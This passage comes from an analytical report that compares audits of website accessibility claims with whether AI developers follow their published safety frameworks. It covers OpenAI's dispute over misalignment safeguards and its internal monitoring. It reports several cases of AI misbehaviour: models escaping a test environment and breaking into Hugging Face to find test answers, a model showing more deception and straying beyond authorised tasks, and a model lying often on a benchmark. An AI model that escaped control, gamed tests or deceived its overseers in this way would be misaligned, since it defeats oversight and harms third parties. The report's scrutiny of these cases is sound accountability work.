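When GDS first looked, 85% of the websites and apps had a statement, but very few of the statements met the legal requirements:

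| Type of test | Statements that met the requirements at first | Statements that met them at the end | Completed cases in which GDS recommended no further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 8% | 65% | 70% |
| Detailed | 4% | 88% | 50% |
| Mobile app | 0% | 76% | 60% |

A statement could fail because it left out a mandatory sentence or because nobody had reviewed it in the past year, so the first column does not measure how many statements were false. But inspectors also commonly found barriers that the statement did not list, as well as promises to fix a problem by a date that had already passed. Some organisations had copied the government's sample statement without replacing the sample text.

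After each inspection, GDS sent the organisation a list of problems and normally gave it 12 weeks to fix them. In the simplified tests, 303 websites had reached an acceptable standard by the 12-week check, and the total rose to 640 after further correspondence. "Acceptable" meant that the organisation had fixed the problems or had a short-term plan for the rest, so some of the 640 still had barriers when GDS closed the case. Organisations fixed 53% of the individual problems that the simplified tests found and left 14% unfixed. GDS could not retest the other 33%, because the page had gone or the organisation had not replied.

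Where organisations didn't cooperate or left most problems unfixed, GDS's findings could lead to a letter from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the rules in Great Britain. The Commission wrote to 93 public bodies in England and Wales, and 66 of them complied without formal enforcement, so pressure from an inspector appears to work, at least for a while.

The improvement did not always last. GDS compared results for 47 websites that it first tested in 2020 or 2021 and later retested. The average number of problems per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0, although changes in method account for some of that. Six of the 23 sites that had satisfied GDS the first time did not when retested. GDS noticed that knowledge of accessibility can disappear when staff leave or change jobs.

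Recent results from the European Union are harder to combine. The European Commission (2022) evaluated the Web Accessibility Directive for 2018 to 2021, and later figures come from individual countries. In Ireland, the National Disability Authority's *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025* records a rise in the average accessibility score of websites under simplified review, from 46.1% in 2024 to 55.25% in 2025. Those scores don't measure whether the websites' accessibility statements are accurate. Countries also test differently. Austria's simplified checks are purely automated, according to digitalbarrierefrei.at, the country's monitoring site, whereas British inspectors also test by hand. Austria could therefore report fewer faults simply because its checks leave out manual tests, such as navigating a page with the Tab key.

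### When the inspector is the agency itself

The United States relies on agencies to assess themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA) sends them a questionnaire each year and publishes the combined results. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, published in March 2026, gives an average conformance score of 1.96 out of 5, based on agencies' answers. GSA classes this score as low. About half the agencies said they did not routinely test their technology for accessibility. Fewer than 30% said they almost always checked whether the technology their suppliers delivered met the Section 508 standards.

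Agencies also reported on their ten most visited public web pages. According to GSA's *Findings*, 37% of those pages conformed fully, but 12 of the 60 agencies had not tested any of them. GSA warns against comparing the 37% with previous years' figures because it changed the questions and fewer agencies took part. ADA Compliance Pros, a compliance company, quotes GSA as saying that it used no independent validation and that 43 agencies did not respond.

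The gap between the American 37% and the British result, in which fewer than 1% of websites passed a simplified test, does not show that American agencies exaggerate. The American figure counts single pages, while a British website had to pass on every page that the inspectors chose. If each page had a 37% chance of passing, independently of the others, a site with five inspected pages would pass only 0.7% of the time. Pages on the same site tend to share faults, so the real calculation is less simple, but the different counting methods could explain most of the gap.

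The American figures show that organisations will report poor results about themselves. However, these agencies had less reason to exaggerate than a vendor, since they do not lose sales by admitting that their websites are inaccessible. GSA nevertheless wants Congress to direct agencies to independently validate the conformance of their most heavily used public services.

### How rare a true claim should be

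Most home pages fail automated accessibility testing, which is a reason to check a claim of full conformance before believing it. Every year WebAIM runs its WAVE tool on the home pages of the top million websites. WebAIM (2019) found WCAG failures on 97.8% of them. That figure fell to 94.8% in 2025 and rose to 95.9% in 2026, according to Ott's compilation of the annual results. The average number of errors per page fell from 59.6 in 2019 to 51 in 2025 and then, WebAIM reports, rose to 56.1 in 2026.

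Most of these errors are simple. WebAIM (2025) put 96% of them into six categories, including low-contrast text, images without descriptions and unlabelled form fields. Software can detect only some kinds of failure, so the share of home pages that conform must be below the 4% or so that pass automated tests.

WebAIM's results give a base rate for conformance, not an error rate for claims, because WebAIM does not select sites that claim to conform, and most of the million probably make no such claim. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 websites conform and say so, and that one in ten of the other 960 falsely claims to conform. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but it would mean that 96 of the 136 claims, or 71%, were false. When conformance is rare, false claims can outnumber true ones even if only a small share of nonconforming sites make them.

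Out-Law, a legal news service, describes two British investigations from 2004 that together suggest sites claiming to be accessible were much more likely to pass testing than ordinary sites, even though many of the claims were false. In one, automated tests showed that 81% of 1,000 websites failed to reach the lowest level of the first version of WCAG. In the other, the testing company SciVisum looked at more than 100 sites that claimed to be accessible and found that 40% did not meet the checkpoints they claimed. The comparison is rough because the samples were different and the methods may have been too.

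### Ignorance, staleness and deceit

A claim may be inaccurate because the organisation did not understand the standard, left an outdated document in place, or lied. These causes call for different remedies, and the evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

Some vendors clearly misunderstood the requirements. One told DeLancey's library that users could skip repeated navigation links because its "pages can be bookmarked", which is a different function. Others reported failing a checkpoint on text-only pages when they did not need to meet it. A dishonest vendor would have no reason to invent a failure. When GDS surveyed organisations it had inspected, 53% of the 276 that replied named awareness of the regulations as a barrier, and 45% named training. These answers probably overstate the role of ignorance, since it is less embarrassing to admit than indifference.

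Outdated reports are common, but their effect on accuracy is harder to measure. Willis and O'Reilly thought they probably explained many of the mismatches they found, because a vendor can publish a correct report and redesign its search page a month later. But an old report can still be accurate. Zavala and Reidsma found that all the serious problems Oxford University Press had admitted to in 2017 were still there more than two years later. None of the three library studies gives separate error rates for old and new reports, so we can't tell from them how much regular updates would help.

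To prove deceit, a researcher would need evidence of what the vendor knew, such as an internal list of faults that contradicted the published report. The librarians had no access to such evidence. Some of their findings count against widespread lying. Vendors often admitted to expensive failures, and nearly half of the vendors in DeLancey's study whose products included video or other multimedia said they did not comply at all on that point. One vendor that had wrongly marked a checkpoint as not applicable apologised when DeLancey's library queried it, and promised to correct both the report and the product. Another vendor forbade the library to scan its platform, which looks worse, although it may have had reasons unrelated to accessibility.

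Many errors may come from vendors that did not look for problems and so had no "known defects" to report. One vendor wrote that its forms "should" work with assistive technology but gave no sign of having tried them. Pressing the Tab key a few times would have revealed the trap on the Taylor & Francis page. The company may never have tried this, or may have tried it before a redesign, and its report would read the same either way.

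AI developers should understand the safety frameworks they wrote, but they can still be wrong about what their models can do. A system card can also go out of date if the developer keeps changing the model after release. A developer that avoids looking for a problem may be the hardest to hold to account. Under California's good-faith exception, a court would have to decide whether a developer can reasonably vouch for something nobody has tested.

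## Do AI developers follow the safety frameworks they publish?

A librarian who doubts an ACR can open the product and press the Tab key to check whether it works with a keyboard. But most of what an AI developer promises in a safety framework happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see which tests it runs or who approves a release. Researchers checking whether developers keep these promises have mostly had to rely on what the developers publish about themselves.

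### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, to report on the models' abilities and limits, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. These commitments are looser than most safety frameworks, but they raise the same difficulty, because nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

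Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

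A zero in this study could mean that a company had broken a promise, or that it had kept the promise but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Some of the eleven probably have security measures but don't describe them publicly because the details could help thieves.

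A high score can also mislead. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of those got full credit for that reason. ACRs have the same weakness, since a product without video can earn "Supports" for captions. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

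The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may keep more of their promises, or they may have more staff to write about them. The study deliberately excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The scores are best read as a measure of how well companies document their commitments.

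### A report card for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, including press reports, results from safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades:

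| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The last column grades each company's published framework, not whether the company follows it. The grade reflects how thoroughly the framework identifies risks, whether its thresholds are measurable, what safeguards it plans and who is responsible for them. A company could get a good grade for a thorough framework that it ignores.

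The risk assessment grades come closer to measuring what companies do, because the Future of Life Institute asked its reviewers to judge the assessments companies had carried out rather than those they had promised. Most of the evidence still came from the companies. The institute says it can't verify their claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. Librarians who tested the same assumption about accessibility conformance reports (ACRs) found only about one in twenty entirely correct.

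The index also covers three sets of rules on safety frameworks. One of its 37 indicators concerns the promise that leading AI companies made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write frameworks for severe risks and keep to them. Another gives credit for signing the EU's Code of Practice, which shows only that a company has agreed to follow the Code. For California's SB 53, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions as background but did not ask them to judge compliance, so Anthropic's C+ is almost no evidence of whether it has obeyed that law.

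### Checking one release at a time

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, checks individual releases against specific promises, which is closer to what Zavala and Reidsma did with library databases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the group, describes several cases.

In the simplest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A numerical limit is the nearest thing in a safety framework to WCAG's contrast ratio, since anyone can compare a model's score with the limit, but xAI could still argue about which models it covered.

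It is less clear whether Google followed its framework. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had run further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google may have kept its promise to test if it ran the extra evaluations, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

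The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often developers comply. Gallagher also cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

The most detailed dispute so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company treated as "High" capability for cybersecurity. A model has High capability if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

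OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to this rating. Some are meant to stop criminals from misusing the model, and the system card describes these at length. Others guard against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

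Four passages in the framework bear on the dispute:

| Part of the framework | Wording | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | OpenAI must have safeguards of a High standard "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" | The critics', because it sets no condition about autonomy |
| Risks of High cyber capability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could evade OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | OpenAI's, if the safeguards are only for this risk |
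| Response to long-range autonomy | For a model with High capability in any tracked area, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" | Unclear, because it could cover every such model or only the autonomous ones |
| Appendix C.2, on misalignment safeguards | OpenAI may rely on a lack of autonomy if "capability evaluations show the model cannot act autonomously" | Mostly the critics', because OpenAI has to show the lack of autonomy |

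Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions without human direction that is long enough to complete a task such as a cyberattack. The first passage covers large-scale use of the model within OpenAI, so the safeguards could have been due before the public release.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and might suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. Its "intended meaning" was that they are needed only when the capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, so on this reading the model did not need the safeguards. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

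This reading has some merit. The framework describes its safeguards as targeted at particular risks, and OpenAI chooses them by first working out how a harm could happen. If a model can't act for long on its own, it is hard to see how it could quietly disable the company's controls, and safeguards against that might be pointless.

The text still fits the critics' reading better. The phrase "in conjunction with" is part of the description of the risk, and the safeguard listed beside it has no such condition. The appendix further weakens OpenAI's position because it treats a lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the requirement, so the requirement must already apply. It also calls for evaluations to establish that lack of autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote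 that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

At least one outsider had read OpenAI's framework roughly as the Midas Project later did, long before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, summarised the new framework in April 2025 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He listed misalignment safeguards among the things that High cyber capability would trigger for large-scale internal use, but qualified this with "probably".

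### Could OpenAI show that the model lacked autonomy?

Under either reading, a good test of autonomy would have done much to settle the matter, but OpenAI did not have one. "We do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy," OpenAI wrote in the system card, so it had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

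The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI took its performance to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched it make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But OpenAI counted an attack as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the model failed the scenarios that most depended on evading defences. It also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set from Irregular, a security company.

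These results are compatible with OpenAI's judgement that the model was not yet autonomous enough to be dangerous, but they fall well short of the appendix's standard, which is evaluations that "show" the model could not act autonomously.

As partial protection, OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the models its staff were using, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring worked after the fact, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the requirement applied, OpenAI's best defence was the proxy tests.

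Everyone who made these decisions worked for OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule it or decide without it, though the board can reverse their decisions. No outsider had the authority to check the judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex before the release, but none of this shows that the judgement was wrong.

### What became of the allegation

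OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

An investigator would first have to establish which document OpenAI had to follow. The company also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures as in SB 53. The Preparedness Framework covers much larger harms, involving thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI relies on the governance framework to satisfy California, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not be a violation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic also wrote a separate, much thinner framework for SB 53. The state may therefore be unable to punish a company for breaking a promise in its best-known safety document.

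The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, and reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

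The break-in involved later models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But it does show how quickly a developer's reason for not applying a safeguard can stop being valid. Five months after OpenAI said that only autonomous models needed the protection, it had models that could attack another company without human direction.

The incident also exposed vague wording in OpenAI's definition of its highest risk level, "Critical". One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Johnston agreed, but conceded to Nolan that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to count. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

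Nolan's July article mentions no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack.

### When OpenAI stopped work

In August 2026 OpenAI did slow its work on Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Astra did well enough in evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI reached this conclusion on 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened its security controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

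The delay had grown by 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff now had to pause a suspicious activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

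OpenAI applied its highest risk rating to its own product and accepted what it called "great cost and delays", which is good evidence that frameworks can affect behaviour. Vendors face no comparable demand when they complete an Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR). They can write "Does Not Support" in every row and keep selling the software.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls. It might answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating on 7 August, or that it specified the safeguards the same day, which would make the required halt very short. OpenAI also wrote in the *Preparedness Framework* that it expected to update the framework before any of its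 models reached this level. It was still planning that update on 18 August, so it was working out how to respond to a Critical model after it had probably built one.

The framework wasn't OpenAI's only reason to pause. The company also cited the Hugging Face incident, and its models' break-in to someone else's computers was reason for caution even without a framework. The company had already paused internal access to a different model without citing a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited use by staff had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman presented the August slowdown as a promise kept, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Both the incident and the promise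 may have motivated the pause, but the public evidence doesn't show how much the framework contributed.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Losing a release is expensive, so this case suggests bad test results can outweigh commercial pressure. But a company standard isn't necessarily a published commitment, and outsiders can't tell whether the framework would have allowed OpenAI to release the model anyway. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

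The costs may explain why OpenAI wanted its competitors to face similar rules. In August it asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, to require monitoring during development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an AI executive who thought stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

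Announced pauses are weak evidence of how often developers comply, because a company has much more reason to publicise a decision to stop than a questionable decision to continue.

### Who decides what a requirement meant

Suppose the company with the mouse-only sign-up button falsely enters "Supports" in the keyboard row of its ACR. A buyer finds the fault, and the company replies that it always thought the keyboard criterion applied only to products designed for screen readers. Although a vendor may define its own ratings, it can't change the WCAG criteria, so the buyer can look up the keyboard criterion, see that it contains no such condition and ignore the excuse.

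WCAG needs interpretation, and W3C has changed the standard's effect after publication, as it did with the rule on well-formed code. But that change applied to everyone, and no vendor could have made it alone to improve its own conformance report.

OpenAI wrote the requirement for misalignment safeguards, rated the model that triggered it, chose the proxy tests, and then explained what the requirement had meant. Its staff were already using the model when it published the explanation. A developer in that position can describe its safeguards accurately and still claim compliance by adopting a narrower reading of its own rule.

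The explanation may well have been sincere. People often draft rules badly and notice only when a real case comes up, and Stein-Perlman's "probably" suggests that the wording needed work. OpenAI was also unusually open. In its own system card, it published the note on ambiguity and acknowledged the weakness of its autonomy tests and the limits of its monitoring, and the critics built much of their case on those admissions. A developer that adopted the narrower reading without mentioning it would have given them far less evidence, just as Taylor & Francis's perfect accessibility report looked better than ProQuest's honest one.

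SB 53 lets developers fix a badly worded rule by changing the framework and publishing their reasons. Johnston complained to Nolan that the law requires little more than this, and that OpenAI could have clarified the rule before the release. A developer that calls its new reading of a rule a clarification may avoid even that duty, because by its own account it has changed nothing.

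## Partial claims and legal exceptions

OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by citing a condition that its critics could not find in the safeguard it had promised. Accessibility rules usually set out their exceptions in advance, with reasons. Some exceptions are unavoidable, since a town can't quickly caption every video it has ever posted, but an organisation can also use one to keep making a claim without doing the work that the claim requires. An exception is easier to trust if the organisation says what it has left out and why, if the exception expires, and if someone else can review it.

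### What a page owner may leave out

WCAG 2 conformance applies to whole pages, so a page can fail because of content its owner didn't write. For example, a newspaper's article page may conform until a reader posts a photograph without a description in the comments. The newspaper has two options under WCAG 2. It can monitor outside content and repair any failure within two business days, in which case the page can still conform. Or it can publish a statement of partial conformance, which says that the page doesn't conform but would without certain parts.

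BOIA's *WCAG and Accessibility*, a guide from an accessibility company, quotes W3C's wording for a statement of partial conformance. The statement opens with "This page does not conform" and ends with a list of the parts "from uncontrolled sources". The owner must describe those parts so that users can recognise them. "Everything we don't control" is not enough unless the page marks those parts.

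The other kind of partial conformance that wcag22aa-org describes concerns languages. If no screen reader can pronounce a language, a page in that language will fail however well its author writes the code. The author can say so and name the language.

Both statements begin with an admission of failure, which makes them more honest than most partial claims, but they can still mislead readers about how much is missing. Suppose a town uses the booking software with the mouse-only sign-up button to let residents reserve tennis courts. The town can't edit the software, so it might say that the page would conform if the booking tool were removed, even though residents visit the page to use that tool.

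Such a statement would not excuse the town legally either. ADA Compliance Pros points out that W3C's provision covers what an owner may claim, while the owner's duty to fix third-party content depends on a legal exception. Because the town chose the booking tool, it is still responsible for the tool under US rules.

### How much is "partially"?

Vendors use the word "partially" much more loosely. Promet Source's *Understanding VPAT® Conformance Levels*, a web company's guide, describes a hypothetical federal buyer wondering whether "Partially Supports" means 80% conformance or 20%. Under ITI's definitions, which The Washington Post repeats in its own report, a vendor should enter "Does Not Support" when most of the functionality fails, so "Partially Supports" ought to cover anything from one small fault to failure in about half of the product.

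Some accessibility consultants, however, use "Does Not Support" only for products that fail the criterion everywhere. On that reading, a product partially supports keyboard use even if only one of its 40 forms works with a keyboard. Vendors also have no standard unit for counting functionality. One vendor could count the sign-up form as one function out of 40, while another could count the form's button as one control out of 2,000.

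How much a buyer learns from the rating therefore depends on the remark beside it. If the remarks column is empty, the buyer learns only that something is wrong.

### Sites too large to check

Some owners say they can't verify a full claim even for their own content. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) makes their case. It is a working draft that W3C's members had not endorsed, and its editors and authors included people from Amazon, which has an interest in the subject.

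The case is still a good one. An automated test would accept "red, white, and blue bird" as the description of an image that a person would recognise as the American Airlines logo. A person therefore has to check such descriptions, but the largest sites may change thousands of times a second. They also build pages differently for different users, so a tester never sees every version. On such a site, visitors may replace the outside content hundreds of times within the two business days allowed for repairing it.

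Human testers also make mistakes. W3C cites 2012 research in which two experienced evaluators, even with their results pooled, found at most 76% of the true problems and reported some false ones.

W3C warns that failures on large sites are still likely to be barriers for someone, and it doesn't conclude that these sites should be excused. It suggests ways to prevent failures, such as building pages from templates that experts have already checked. However, a site can fail to conform even when each of its components conforms. A button that passes in a designer's test may fail on a real page if another developer has chosen unreadable colours for it or added a script that intercepts the Tab key. A link that skips past the menus works only if the page contains its target.

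Testing a sample of pages has a similar weakness. If 1% of the pages on a 10,000-page site have a serious fault, a random sample of 30 pages will miss all 100 faulty pages about 74% of the time. The owner could truthfully write "We found no failures on these 30 pages in March", which would be useful to know but would not justify "This site conforms". Some owners instead claim that their site "substantially conforms", a phrase for which W3C's draft found no agreed definition.

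AI developers have a harder version of this problem because users can type anything. A developer may try thousands of prompts without finding the one that defeats a safeguard. It can still report which tests it ran and on which version of the model. Because developers can't test every prompt, they have reason to make narrower claims than a general assurance of safety.

### When access costs too much

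American law lets a public body do less than the standard requires if full compliance would impose "undue financial and administrative burdens" or fundamentally alter the service. The reasoning is that a small library should not have to close to pay for repairs to its website, and that making a service accessible should not turn it into a different service. Private businesses have similar defences under another part of the ADA.

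The Justice Department's rule for state and local governments (Federal Register, 2024) makes the defence hard to use casually. The head of the public body or a delegate must make the decision after considering all the resources available for the service, and must put the reasons in writing. If someone challenges the decision, the body must prove that compliance would impose the burden it claims. Even if it succeeds, it must do whatever else it can to give people with disabilities the benefit of the service.

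The rule also makes an exception for failures with minimal impact. A body that falls short of WCAG still complies if it can show that people with disabilities can get the same information and complete the same transactions, with equivalent privacy, independence and ease. Text with a contrast ratio of 4.45 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1 might qualify. The mouse-only button would not, because a keyboard user couldn't complete the transaction. This is a better test of a failure's importance than a vendor's ratings, because it depends on what people can do rather than on how much of the product fails.

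In the European Union, the equivalent defence is disproportionate burden. Under the Web Accessibility Directive, a public body weighs its size, resources and costs against the benefit to people with disabilities, considering how often people use the content. Under the directive's preamble, lack of priority, time or knowledge is not a legitimate reason. The body must carry out an assessment and explain in its accessibility statement which requirements it could not meet. Britain adopted the same approach while it was a member.

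Anyone can find these claims by reading the statements. Checking whether a real assessment supports them is harder, because the body must publish its explanation but not its calculations. An inspector who asks for the assessment may be the only outsider to see it.

The European Accessibility Act has stricter documentation rules for private companies. In most cases, a company that claims a disproportionate burden must document its assessment and keep the results for five years. A service provider must also repeat the assessment at least every five years. A burden that was disproportionate in 2025 may no longer be so in 2030 if the company has grown or the repair has become cheaper.

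### Five exceptions for American public bodies

The Justice Department also exempted five kinds of content outright, so that governments could spend their effort on current and commonly used material first. The Department of Justice's *New Rule on the Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps* (2024), a fact sheet, gives the reasons and examples:

| Exempt content | Why | What the exception does not cover |
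|---|---|---|
| Archived web content | It is often outdated, unneeded or available elsewhere | New council minutes placed in the archive, or an old spreadsheet that staff later edit |
| Old PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations and word-processing files | Governments have many, and they can be hard to repair | A 2020 licence application that people still use |
| Posts by members of the public | The government may be unable to change them | The message board itself, or a calendar or payment tool that the government added |
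| Password-protected files about one person, property or account | Making them all accessible at once is hard, and the recipient may not need it | The same bill as a web page, or a notice to all customers about higher rates |
| Old social media posts | Repairing them all may be impossible, and few people need them | Posts made after the compliance date |

Under these exceptions, the government doesn't have to meet WCAG in advance, but it must still serve the person who asks. A resident with low vision can still request a large-print water bill. That helps, but the resident has to ask and wait, while other people can just open the file.

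The Department had proposed further exceptions for some university and school course content, but dropped them in response to public comments. It rejected requests to make the archive exception expire, explaining in the Federal Register that governments would need time to design their archives and decide what belonged in them. This is a good reason to set a late expiry date, but it hardly explains the decision not to set one.

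### The deadline that moved

The Department of Justice began work on web accessibility rules in 2010 and finished those for state and local governments in 2024. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. On 20 April 2026, the Department extended that deadline to 26 April 2027. It also moved the deadline for smaller governments from 26 April 2027 to 26 April 2028. The changes took effect immediately, and the public could comment only afterwards.

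The Department said it had overestimated how much staff and technology these bodies would have. In particular, generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. School associations had written that many districts had limited money and staff, and one feared that the deadline would push schools into rapid "box-checking". This is a serious argument for delay, because a rushed district might well publish a neat accessibility statement for a website that disabled people still couldn't use.

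The Department's other reasons were weaker. It complained that WCAG links to explanatory pages that W3C can change without notice, which made the law uncertain. But the rule adopts the fixed 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, and W3C's advice about how to meet a criterion doesn't change the criterion. Some of the evidence also came from advocates for small governments, whose deadline was still a year away.

Bodies that could not comply in time could have used the burden defence, but each would have had to assess its resources and write down its reasons. The Department said the delay would benefit these bodies by letting them skip this analysis and work on their websites instead. It also argued that a body could lose time and money even if it won in court. Both points are fair, but the delay replaced an exception that each body had to justify with one that covers every body, including those that were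 ready.

The delay also widens some of the other exceptions. The exemptions for archives, old documents and old social media posts all depend on a body's compliance date, so moving that date by a year made another year's worth of inaccessible material eligible. A PDF newsletter that a city published in June 2026 would have had to meet WCAG under the original deadline, but the city can now treat it as an old document. The Department recognised that some people would have to request accessible versions of documents and wait for them.

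In *NFB v. DOJ* (2026), a complaint filed on 21 May, the National Federation of the Blind argues that the delay is unlawful because the public had no chance to comment first and the government's evidence did not support its reasons. It also says its members had relied on the original rule. The suit also challenges a parallel extension by the Department of Health and Human Services for organisations it funds (Jenkins and Vu, 2026).

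Some evidence suggests that the original deadline was changing behaviour. The librarians whom Tucker and colleagues interviewed before the delay felt pressure from the approaching deadline, and one had moved from only collecting vendors' reports to testing them. The librarians also found many vendors unaware of the new requirements or unprepared for them. The interviews therefore support both the Department's view that organisations weren't ready and its critics' view that the deadline was making them prepare.

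### California's exceptions for AI developers

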